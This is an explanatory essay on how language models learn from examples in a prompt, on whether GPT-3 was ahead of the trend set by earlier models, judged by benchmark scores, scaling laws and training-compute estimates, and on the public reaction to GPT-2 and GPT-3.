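*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared correct and random labels on the examples in the prompt. It tested six language models, from a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Correctly labelled examples generally improved scores a lot compared with no examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly every case, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

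Giving every example a wrong label often did little harm. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain from examples on multiple-choice questions when every answer in the prompt was wrong. On classification, it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples.

Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points. When they used random English words as labels, scores fell by 5 to 16 points under the usual way of scoring answers. When the examples no longer paired texts with labels, scores were about the same as with no examples, or lower. The models needed the prompt to show the kind of input text, the possible answers and the format.

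Min and colleagues say that whether the models learned depends on the definition of learning. Their results suggest that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means picking up the connection between inputs and labels. The models do learn under a broader definition that includes adapting to a format and a set of possible answers.

The averages hide some exceptions. On sentiment in financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Some models, including GPT-2, did little better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, at least under the usual scoring, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. All 26 datasets came from established benchmarks in ordinary language. Min and colleagues note that correct answers may matter more in artificial tasks, which would include the letter puzzles.

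### What larger models learned from examples

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured recognition and learning separately and compared them across model sizes. They used random labels to measure recognition. To measure learning, they removed any description of the task from the prompt and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. They randomly chose which symbol replaced which label for each test question, so "positive" might be 0 in one prompt and 1 in the next. They ran both tests on 16 classification datasets, using the original GPT-3 at four sizes and two families of models from Meta.

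Recognition barely improved with larger models or longer prompts. With eight randomly labelled examples, the GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters already beat guessing by around 10 points.

Larger models did learn better from the examples in the prompt. Small models did poorly with arbitrary labels, no matter how many examples they had. The largest GPT-3 model, with 16 examples, did as well with arbitrary labels as with the real ones.

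These results limit what Min and colleagues' finding can show about GPT-3. Most of their experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer and prompts with 16 examples. Pan and colleagues also found little difference between correct and random labels in small models, but the difference widened as models and prompts grew. That fits the earlier observation that examples raised benchmark scores more in larger versions of GPT-3. If recognition is already present at 350 million parameters, it can't explain much of that increase on tasks like these.

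Pan and colleagues call task learning an emergent ability, but they tested no GPT-3 model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so their results can't show whether it arrived suddenly in that range. Accuracy with arbitrary labels also rose more steeply for judging sentiment than for the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The learning was fairly modest. A model that can already tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones only has to work out which kind is labelled 0 and which is labelled 1. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they might have measured an advanced form of task recognition.

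Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, set a harder test by flipping the labels, so that the examples contradicted what the model had learned in training. They used 16 examples of each label and averaged the results over six tasks with two possible answers. Small models mostly ignored the flipped labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model of undisclosed size, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually followed the flipped labels. Accuracy fell as low as 31% among Google's PaLM models, which differ only in size.

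The original GPT-3 fell only to about 50%. The flipped examples had weakened its usual answers without replacing them, so Jerry Wei and colleagues classed even the 175-billion-parameter version as a "small" model. The clearest sign that a model can learn from examples that contradict its training therefore appeared in later models than the GPT-3 of 2020. Size may not be the only reason, because OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 differently.

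When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the size at which models began to succeed varied by task. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored around chance, and the 540-billion model scored well above it. On a hate-speech dataset, PaLM's accuracy had already jumped at 62 billion. On several other datasets, including film reviews, even small models did better than chance. The largest models could also do linear classification, sorting lists of numbers into two groups by whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. This is better evidence of learning from the examples than working out that "foo" stands for "positive", because a model can't recognise the right grouping from the meaning of the numbers.

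Some evidence also suggests that recognition and learning interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) followed both abilities through pre-training and found that they competed. The stronger the competition, the worse the models did at in-context learning overall. The researchers combined two small models using a method that adapts to this competition, and the pair beat a single model more than twice as large. How well a model uses examples therefore depends on how its training went as well as on its size.

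### The same examples in a different order

Small changes to a prompt can have very large effects, which complicates all these experiments. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others. Its accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time, depending only on the order of the four reviews.

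They traced this to three biases. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt, labels that appeared near its end, and words that are common in ordinary text. When the prompt gave three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. The first bias also explains why adding a single example can lower accuracy. On DBPedia, where the model sorts short texts into 14 topics, accuracy dropped from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model kept repeating that example's topic.

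The researchers' remedy resembles the correction that OpenAI had used on three multiple-choice datasets. They divided each label's probability by its probability when a meaningless input such as "N/A" replaced the review:

corrected score(label) = P(label | prompt and review) / P(label | prompt and "N/A")

In one case, the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% when the input was "N/A". After the correction, a real review counts as positive only if the model gives "positive" a probability above 61.8%, instead of 50%. The method needs no additional labelled data.

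This correction to how the answers were read raised the largest GPT-3 model's zero-shot accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on AGNews, a set of news stories in four categories. With the correction, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reached 63.2%, 19 points more than the largest model without it, which is 65 times its size.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) studied how the order of examples in a prompt affected GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of six sizes. A good order for one model was often bad for another. An order that gave one GPT-2 model 88.7% accuracy gave the next smaller GPT-2 model only 51.6%. This is a problem for any scaling curve that uses the same prompt at every size, since a model may score badly just because the prompt doesn't suit it.

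Larger models were sometimes much less sensitive to the prompt. On film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 10.8 points for GPT-2 and 0.6 points for the largest GPT-3 model. Some of the improvement in scaling curves therefore comes from larger models being less affected by poor prompts.

Trying all 24 orders to find the best one requires additional labelled questions, which someone with only four labelled examples doesn't have. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, citing a 2021 paper by Perez and colleagues, argue that such tuning departs from true few-shot learning. A score obtained this way overstates what a user could achieve with the examples in the prompt alone. OpenAI had used additional labelled questions to choose the number of examples in some GPT-3 prompts, which is a milder form of the same problem.

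Lu, Bartolo and colleagues proposed a way to choose the order of the examples without anyone having to label more texts. The language model writes new texts in the style of the examples, and the method picks the orders that leave the model least overconfident when it classifies those texts.

### What GPT-2 could already do

Tuning the prompt on labelled data exaggerates how useful a model is to someone with only a few examples, but it is a reasonable way to look for hidden skills. There are only 24 ways to order four examples, and the order contains no information about how to judge a film review. If one order leads to 90% accuracy, the model must already have been able to tell most good reviews from bad ones.

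GPT-2 passes this test. With the best order of four examples, its accuracy on film reviews exceeded 90%, comparable to that of systems trained on more than 60,000 labelled examples. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues also compared it with the largest GPT-3 model on 11 classification datasets, averaging over several sets of examples. In the table below, "picked without labels" refers to their method, and "best orders" are those that scored highest against the true answers.

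| Few-shot score (%) | GPT-2, average order | GPT-2, picked without labels | GPT-2, best orders | GPT-3 (175B), average order | GPT-3 (175B), picked without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 66.8 | 76.7 | 86.1 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 77.6 | 79.3 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| Subjective or objective sentences (Subj) | 59.7 | 69.7 | 79.9 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 55.0 | 56.8 | 58.2 | 70.8 | 71.9 |
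| Mean of all 11 datasets | 62 | 68 | 75 | 81 | 81 |

When example orders are picked in the same way for both models, GPT-3's average lead shrinks from 19 points to 13. Roughly 30% of the original gap on these tasks therefore came from prompts that suited GPT-2 badly. The best orders would bring GPT-2 to within 6 points of GPT-3's average, but that comparison is unfair because GPT-3 would also gain from a search for its best orders.

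In tests by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, the correction for biased answers also raised GPT-2's zero-shot accuracy, from 44% to 60% on classifying news by topic and from 24% to 37% on classifying questions by the type of answer required.

Poorly ordered examples don't account for all of GPT-2's weak scores. On RTE, always giving the more common answer would score 52.7%, and GPT-2 reached only 58.2% even with its best orders. GPT-3 scored 70.8% with ordinary orders, so a better arrangement of examples falls far short of explaining its lead. The 11 datasets also involve only choosing from a short list of labels, so they give no reason to think that GPT-2 could have translated well or added three-digit numbers with the right prompt.

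The GPT-2 paper reports no tests of classifying sentiment or news topics. In 2021, researchers showed how well GPT-2 could do both, using the same model OpenAI had built in 2019. They only needed to give it a few labelled examples and try them in different orders.

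## Was GPT-3 ahead of the trend set by earlier models?

GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, probably by about a year, mainly because OpenAI spent more on training. It used roughly 20 times as much computation as Microsoft had used for the largest comparable model, announced less than four months earlier. For its size, GPT-3 predicted text about as well as OpenAI's researchers expected. Few-shot prompts widened its lead on some tasks. However, the developers of the models between GPT-2 and GPT-3 published no results with such prompts, so some of what looked new in May 2020 may have been possible earlier.

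### The models in between

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | How the developer tested it on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | Zero-shot, sometimes with examples in the prompt |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | Zero-shot |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | Fine-tuned |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | Zero-shot and fine-tuned |
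| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot |

Megatron-LM was mostly an engineering project. A model with several billion parameters doesn't fit in the memory of one graphics processor (GPU), so Nvidia's researchers worked out how to split each layer across several GPUs. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes a model with GPT-2's design and 8.3 billion parameters, which the researchers believed was the largest of its kind at the time. They gave it only two zero-shot tests and no others, measuring its perplexity on Wikipedia articles and running LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage.

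Google built T5 for fine-tuning. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) treats every task as turning one text into another, as the language decathlon did in 2018. T5 learned from raw text by reconstructing passages that the researchers had randomly corrupted. T5 is therefore a less natural fit for few-shot prompts, which rely on a model continuing a text from where it stops.

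Turing-NLG was the earlier model closest to GPT-3 in design and date. Microsoft's post announcing it, *Turing-NLG*, uses "zero shot" to mean answering a question without a passage to consult. For summaries, Microsoft fine-tuned the model on about four million examples. The company noticed that larger models needed fewer training examples to learn a task, but they still needed a few thousand. Only a small group of academics got access to a private demo, so few outsiders could have tried using the model in other ways.

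None of the three developers reported putting solved examples in a prompt, so the record of few-shot prompting has a gap between GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the GPT-3 family.

### LAMBADA, model by model

LAMBADA is the best test for tracking progress over this period because OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft all used it. A person needs at least 50 tokens of the passage to guess its last word, so a model can't do well by looking only at the last few words.

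| Model | Date | Parameters | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | Few-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier language model | 2018 | – | 19 | – |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5B | 52.7 | – |
| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | 8.3B | 66.5 | – |
| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | 17B | 68.0 | – |
| GPT-3 2.7B | May 2020 | 2.7B | 67.1 | 78.1 |
| GPT-3 13B | May 2020 | 13B | 72.5 | 81.3 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175B | 76.2 | 86.4 |

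Radford and colleagues also published a higher score for GPT-2, 63.2%, using a filter that blocked very common words. They added the filter because most of GPT-2's wrong answers continued the sentence instead of ending it. Microsoft points out that neither Megatron-LM nor Turing-NLG used this filter, so 52.7% is the fairer comparison.

When the results in the table are ordered by date, GPT-2 made the largest jump, scoring 34 points higher than the best earlier language model. However, a different kind of system, which could only answer with words from the passage, had already reached 59%.

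After September 2019, progress seemed to stall. Turing-NLG had twice as many parameters as Megatron-LM but raised the record only from 66.51% to 67.98%, according to *bigger is better*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. In April 2020, Bisk and colleagues took this as a sign that adding ever more hardware and data "is not the path forward". Brown and colleagues at OpenAI quoted them and replied that the path still looked promising, because GPT-3 had gained 8 points zero-shot.

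The scores of the smaller GPT-3 models weaken that reply. GPT-3 2.7B scored 67.1% zero-shot, almost as much as Turing-NLG, which is six times its size. From 13 to 175 billion parameters, zero-shot accuracy in the GPT-3 family rose by only 3.7 points. Reading between those two models, a GPT-3 with 17 billion parameters would have scored about 73% zero-shot and 82% few-shot. That makes it possible to split GPT-3's lead over Turing-NLG into rough parts:

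| Change | Accuracy after the change (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-NLG, zero-shot | 68.0 | – |
| OpenAI's data and training, same size | about 72.9 | 4.9 |
| Few-shot prompt, same size | about 81.8 | 8.9 |
| Ten times as many parameters | 86.4 | 4.6 |

So a tenfold increase in size accounts for only about a quarter of the 18-point lead. Bisk and colleagues were largely right that increasing size alone was bringing smaller and smaller gains on this test, but they missed how much other changes could still add. The one-quarter figure is approximate because the teams may have prepared the test passages differently. A significant minority of the passages were also in GPT-3's training data, although Brown and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to its score.

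The few-shot prompt, with 15 solved fill-in-the-blank passages, helped mainly the larger models:

| LAMBADA accuracy (%) | 125M | 350M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 42.7 | 54.3 | 63.6 | 67.1 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 76.2 |
| Few-shot | 22.0 | 40.4 | 57.0 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 |

The zero-shot scores rise smoothly with size, while the few-shot scores jump by 21 points between 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The jump looks somewhat larger because the model with 1.3 billion parameters scored lower than the one with 760 million, which scored 63.2%. Still, every model with at least 2.7 billion parameters scored 9 to 11 points higher with examples than without, while the two smallest scored 21 and 14 points lower.

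The gain appears abruptly as models get larger, but at a size that other laboratories had already passed. If Nvidia's model resembled OpenAI's in this respect, someone could have got a large gain from the same prompt in September 2019, eight months before the GPT-3 paper. The two companies trained their models differently, so nobody can be sure without running the test. Still, LAMBADA scores before GPT-3 may have been held back by the lack of this prompt rather than the lack of a large enough model.

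### What OpenAI expected from a larger model

OpenAI's researchers had published a way to forecast GPT-3's loss four months before they published the model. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how loss had changed across a large number of training runs. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, leaving out the parameters that only store the vocabulary and word positions. With enough data and training, loss followed a power law:

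loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.076

Each doubling of size multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), a drop of only about 5 per cent, but there are almost seven doublings between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.60 at 175 billion, so perplexity per token falls from 10 to 5. These values apply only to OpenAI's web text and its way of splitting words into tokens. The proportional fall should apply more widely, since Kaplan and colleagues found nearly the same exponent on books, Wikipedia and other text the models hadn't trained on.

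At a fixed number of parameters, changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. That made it reasonable to expect that GPT-2 could be improved by enlarging it, without a new design.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model about five times as large and only twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents GPT-3 as a product of this advice, and Brown and colleagues say they followed the same analysis when they trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. Applied literally, the formula gives a model with 300 to 500 billion parameters for the computation GPT-3 used, so GPT-3 was on the small side by that standard.

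Loss in the GPT-3 family stayed close to a power law, as forecast, even though the January paper contained a reason to expect the law to fail at around this scale.

The reason is that two of the paper's own laws contradict each other. If developers follow the advice above, the amount of text grows slowly, and the law for data then allows loss to fall only in proportion to computation^(−0.03). The law for computation predicts a faster fall, in proportion to computation^(−0.05). Eventually the loss predicted by the law for computation is lower than the law for data allows, so at least one of the laws must be wrong by then. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, falls inside that range. Kaplan and colleagues also had no theory that explained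 the laws, and said that without one it was hard to know when to trust them.

GPT-3's perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text long used in language research, provides a separate check. The four GPT-2 models scored 65.9, 47.3, 40.3 and 35.8, from smallest to largest. A power law through the loss of the two largest predicts about 17.6 for a model of GPT-3's size. GPT-3 scored 20.5, which is somewhat worse. Extrapolating from two points across a hundredfold increase in size is crude, but the result gives no sign that GPT-3 did better than its size would suggest.

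The scaling paper was much less specific about abilities, and didn't name any or give the sizes at which they might appear. It warned that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and compared this to economic growth, which is smooth in total but doesn't show which technologies lie behind it.

Kaplan and colleagues did find one hint about in-context learning. Within a passage, loss falls as a power of the token's position, and the exponent was larger in larger models. They took this as a sign that larger models recognise patterns faster. This is compatible with the later finding by Olsson and colleagues that the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th token is nearly the same at every model size, because larger models start from a lower loss. A fall from 3.2 to 2.8 is 13%, while a fall from 2.4 to 2.0 is 17%, so the same absolute drop makes a steeper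 power law. Whether larger models learn more from context therefore depends on whether one measures the drop in absolute or percentage terms.

The curve of loss against computation in the scaling paper has one conspicuous bump, where the networks go from one layer to two. Induction heads, the mechanism Olsson and colleagues proposed for in-context learning, also first become possible with two layers. GPT-3 took hundreds of millions of times more computation to train than networks that small.

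### How much more computation did GPT-3 take?

Kaplan and colleagues give a simple rule for estimating the computation needed to train a model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is usually measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

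Microsoft trained Turing-NLG for 300,000 steps of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, which comes to about 157 billion tokens. It copied this schedule from Megatron-LM to make the two comparable. The rule then gives these estimates:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 8.3B | 157 billion | 91 |
| Turing-NLG | 17B | 157 billion | 186 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7B | 300 billion | 56 |
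| GPT-3 | 175B | 300 billion | 3,650 |

GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train as Turing-NLG and 40 times as much as Megatron-LM. The speeds reported in *Megatron-LM* imply that Nvidia trained its largest model in about nine days on 512 GPUs. At the same speed, GPT-3 would have taken a year to train on those GPUs. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided.

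Was a jump like this already due? The largest models had grown about elevenfold in the year from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG. At that pace, a further tenfold increase to 175 billion parameters would have taken nearly 12 months, and it took three and a half. On size, then, GPT-3 was about eight months early. (Brown and colleagues compare GPT-3 only with "non-sparse" models. Sparse models can have more parameters but use only some of them for each token.)

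Computation is the better measure, but the GPT-2 paper doesn't give the number of training tokens. If GPT-2 trained on about 131 billion, like the standard runs in the scaling paper, it took 14 petaflop/s-days. On that assumption, the computation used to train the largest models rose about 14-fold in the year to February 2020, and GPT-3's further 20-fold increase came about ten months earlier than it would have at that rate. This estimate is rough because it depends on a guess about GPT-2, but it suggests that computation was already growing extremely fast and that OpenAI was less than a year ahead of the trend.

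One could reasonably argue that this was not a discontinuity. If a known law predicts the loss for a given amount of computation, and one company decides to buy more computation, the break is in its budget rather than in the technology. This matters for forecasting, because budgets have limits that outsiders can estimate. But anyone who has to deal with the best available model still faces a sudden change, whatever caused it.

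### Counting the lead in years

To express a lead in years, one compares the time an advance took with the time it would have taken at the earlier rate:

years ahead = improvement / earlier improvement per year − years that actually passed

The difficulty is in choosing the earlier rate. On LAMBADA, language models gained 15.3 points in the year from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG, but nearly all of that came in the first seven months. GPT-3's lead depends on which stretch counts as normal:

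| Earlier rate taken from | GPT-3's lead, zero-shot | GPT-3's lead, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Turing-NLG (12 months) | 3 months | 11 months |
| Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG (5 months) | 2 years | 5 years |

Estimates of how far GPT-3 was ahead of the trend range from three months, which would make it an ordinary step, to five years, which would make it a revolution. The 12-month baseline is safer, since the other rests on a difference of 1.5 points between two models. The few-shot column also compares GPT-3, given examples in its prompt, to earlier models that had none, so it counts the gain from a better test format as progress by the model.

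The Penn Treebank has a longer record of results than LAMBADA. A 2021 estimate based on the trend in earlier records put GPT-3 one or two years ahead of that trend. The best perplexity was 46.5 in 2018, 35.8 with GPT-2 and 20.5 with GPT-3, equivalent to losses per word of 3.84, 3.58 and 3.02.

The estimate assumes a normal rate of progress, which can be calculated. Loss fell by 0.56 in the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3. If GPT-3 was one year ahead, that drop would normally have taken 27 months, so the normal rate was about 0.25 a year, equivalent to perplexity falling by 22% a year. If GPT-3 was two years ahead, the normal rate was about 0.17 a year, or a 16% fall in perplexity.

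Those rates are plausible for a field that usually advances in small steps. However, GPT-2, the last step before GPT-3, cut perplexity by 23% in at most 13 months, and perhaps in far fewer. GPT-3 was no more than about a year ahead of a trend that includes this step, and may not have been ahead at all. If the normal trend excludes it, GPT-2 was already ahead, and the break began in 2019.

The estimate also skips the models in between, because Nvidia and Microsoft didn't report Penn Treebank results. They tested on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, where perplexity fell from 17.5 for GPT-2 to 10.8 for Megatron-LM and 10.2 for Turing-NLG. That is a drop in loss of 0.54 in one year, almost as large as the whole drop on the Penn Treebank between GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-2's training text left out Wikipedia, so some of this may reflect a difference in data. But it makes it very likely that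 Turing-NLG would have beaten GPT-2 on the Penn Treebank too. (OpenAI didn't test GPT-3 on WikiText-103, because the articles were in its training data.)

On a power law drawn between GPT-2 and GPT-3, a model with 17 billion parameters would have a Penn Treebank perplexity of about 27. Starting from that perplexity and using the rates above, GPT-3 was roughly a year ahead of the trend. This agrees fairly well with its lead of eight to ten months by size and computation, as it should if GPT-3's loss was simply what one would predict from its size and computation.

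All of this concerns prediction, or tasks very close to it. On most benchmarks the best systems were fine-tuned, and GPT-3 didn't beat them. Its 71.8 on SuperGLUE was 17 points short of the record, which is no lead at all. Its results on factual questions, answered without looking anything up, were more mixed. Brown and colleagues compare GPT-3 with a version of T5 that had extra training for such questions and then fine-tuning on each dataset:

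| Accuracy (%) | T5, fine-tuned (11B) | GPT-3, few-shot (175B) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions | 44.7 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | 60.5 | 71.2 |

One could argue that this is the wrong record to use, because what was new about GPT-3 was how well it did without fine-tuning. But there is hardly any earlier trend for that kind of performance. On CoQA, the zero-shot score rose from 55 with GPT-2, the first score of its kind, to 81.5 with GPT-3. The method was barely a year old and had no normal rate of progress, so the formula can't be applied here. With only two scores, the gain could be described either as sudden or as part of a steep trend.

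### Can anyone predict abilities from loss?

The Penn Treebank estimate set off an argument among AI forecasters in 2021. Some expected AI to advance along predictable trends, others expected the important changes to arrive with little warning, and both sides thought GPT-3 supported their view.

To the gradualists, GPT-3 was a modest acceleration. They argue that a competent observer in 2018 could have extrapolated from past results and expected a model about this good within a few years, and that GPT-3 proved wrong only those who had predicted, on weak grounds, that progress would slow.

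Their critics answered that perplexity is the wrong thing to predict, because people ultimately care whether a model can write a working program or pick up a task from a few examples. No one had predicted the perplexity at which either would happen.

The LAMBADA scores allow a small test of this. In February 2020, anyone could have extended the zero-shot results of Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG to 175 billion parameters. The slope between the two largest models gives 73%, and the steeper slope between Nvidia's 2.5- and 8.3-billion-parameter models gives 77%. GPT-3 scored 76.2%, so the gradualist method would have worked on this task without using perplexity.

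Extrapolation would have predicted other results less well. GPT-3's few-shot score on LAMBADA, 86.4%, is far outside the predicted range, because the earlier results didn't cover few-shot prompts. On Natural Questions, extending a straight line through the GPT-2 models' scores gives about 10%, but GPT-3 scored 14.6% zero-shot and 29.9% few-shot. For three-digit addition, there was no trend to extrapolate. The critics were therefore right that no one could have used the 2018 trend to predict which abilities GPT-3 would have, but wrong if they meant that trends are useless for predicting scores on tasks.

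A second criticism was that a trend doesn't cause anything. On this view, progress comes from a series of methods that each improve quickly and then level off, and the overall line stays straight only if someone finds the next method in time. For example, Go programs had stagnated before DeepMind's AlphaGo, so a trend line that runs through AlphaGo explains very little.

This warning is sound in general, but it fits GPT-3 less well, since OpenAI got its result by enlarging an existing design, without a new method. Still, the critics had a point that the trend's continuation was news, even to someone who had expected it. OpenAI's researchers had calculated that their scaling law would break down somewhere in a range that included GPT-3's size, and Bisk and colleagues thought that scaling had already run its course.

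The third disagreement was about milestones. The critics said that the events that matter most, such as a model becoming useful without any retraining, happen abruptly and are hard to define even afterwards. Knowing that brain size grew smoothly for a million years wouldn't help anyone predict the date of the moon landing. Gradualists challenged the critics to name in advance something measurable that would jump, and to bet on it. They found it a little suspicious that the smooth quantities were always easy to measure and the abrupt ones weren't.

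Some of GPT-3's measurable abilities did jump. Accuracy on three-digit addition, which is as easy to measure as anything in the paper, rose from 1% to 80% over the last three models, though researchers still dispute how much of that jump comes from the scoring. Few-shot accuracy on LAMBADA rose by 21 points when the model doubled in size. Such jumps are a minority among GPT-3's results, and researchers identified all the known ones after the fact.

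In 2018, neither the people who expected gradual progress nor those who expected jumps had predicted that few-shot learning would work well at 175 billion parameters. That failure counts against either view only if someone had used that view to predict a different result.

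## How did people react to GPT-2 and GPT-3?

GPT-2 made headlines within a day of its announcement, mainly because of the text it generated. The GPT-3 paper drew a less enthusiastic response in May 2020. Excitement became widespread only in July, when people with early access began posting the model's output. Benchmark scores caused little of the excitement about either model. Specialists disagreed about whether GPT-3 was something new or just a larger GPT-2, and some thought it was both.

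People outside OpenAI had different things to go on at each stage:

| Date | What OpenAI released | What outsiders could judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 paper, sample texts and the smallest model | Chosen samples, and a model a thirteenth of the full size |
| May to November 2019 | The three larger GPT-2 models, one at a time | Results from their own prompts |
| 28 May 2020 | GPT-3 paper | Mostly benchmark scores, with some samples |
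| 11 June 2020 | Private access to GPT-3 over the internet | Results from their own prompts, if OpenAI let them in |

### Unicorns and fake news

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, its training data and its training code because people might use them to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

Press coverage of GPT-2 was mostly about its potential to produce fake content. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), published on the day of the announcement, opens with an invented report that Russia has declared war on the United States. A day later, The Independent ran Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019). "Too dangerous" was the newspaper's phrase, while OpenAI had written of "concerns about malicious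 applications". Axios' *Text is the next horizon for deepfakes* (2019) compared GPT-2 to software that fakes video, and Kahn's *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (2019) also started from political disinformation.

OpenAI had encouraged this focus on text. Its post showed samples of GPT-2's writing before any scores and described the results on tasks such as translation as "far from state-of-the-art". The harms it listed were fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam, all of which depend on fluent writing.

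The most famous sample starts from two human-written sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the news report for nine paragraphs, in which a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz describes the valley and speculates about the unicorns' ancestry. The blog post *GPT-2* (2019) reprints the sample in full, including OpenAI's note that it took ten tries. On subjects common in the training data, OpenAI got a reasonable text about half the time. OpenAI picked the published samples by hand, though it believed they were fairly representative.

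Sarah Constantin wrote in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* that the same sample made little sense when she read it more slowly. The unicorns have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. They may also descend from a human and a unicorn, which doesn't explain where unicorns came from. These mistakes are easy to miss when skimming, so a reader's first impression of GPT-2 was probably too favourable.

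Others argued about OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. EFF, a digital rights group, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, and warned against hinting at dangers without evidence. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release because that side had received little careful thought. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported withholding it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make.

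OpenAI released the second-smallest GPT-2 model in May 2019 and the full one in November. By then, as OpenAI acknowledged, other developers had built larger language models. But GPT-2 was still getting attention. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of GPT-2, noted in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* that The New Yorker had run a feature on it and The Economist had interviewed it.

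### A step towards general intelligence?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, Slate Star Codex, made the boldest claims about GPT-2 in 2019. The first of his two essays, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, appeared four days after the announcement. It discusses a sample in which GPT-2 continued a battle scene from a one-sentence prompt about Legolas and Gimli. GPT-2 added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, which were not in the prompt, and the good side won. But Gimli fought in the thick of a battle that he "hadn't taken part in", and a second Ring appeared.

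Alexander thought that GPT-2's writing resembled a dream, and that the two had a similar cause. According to one theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and during sleep it keeps predicting with nothing to correct it. GPT-2 likewise continues a prompt without checking its text against the world. Alexander also offered a more mundane explanation, that any weak prediction machine may sound like this.

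Some of Alexander's readers noticed something closer to zero-shot learning. Another sample began with a request for an essay on the causes of the American Civil War "for today's homework assignment". One reader said the result sounded like a pupil padding an essay to reach a word count. Another replied that this was the interesting part, because GPT-2 had apparently responded to the word "homework" and not just to the subject. The prompt had led GPT-2 to produce a particular kind of writing, much as "TL;DR:" led it to summarise in OpenAI's tests.

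Alexander wrote the second essay, *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, in reply to a machine learning researcher who had called GPT-2 a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher". In the version SSC Podcast (2019) published on 21 February, he compares several plagiarists. A careless one copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word, a better one changes some words, and the best keeps only the underlying idea, which nobody calls plagiarism. Alexander thinks GPT-2 writes battle scenes by condensing a huge number of human ones, and that people do the same, only better.

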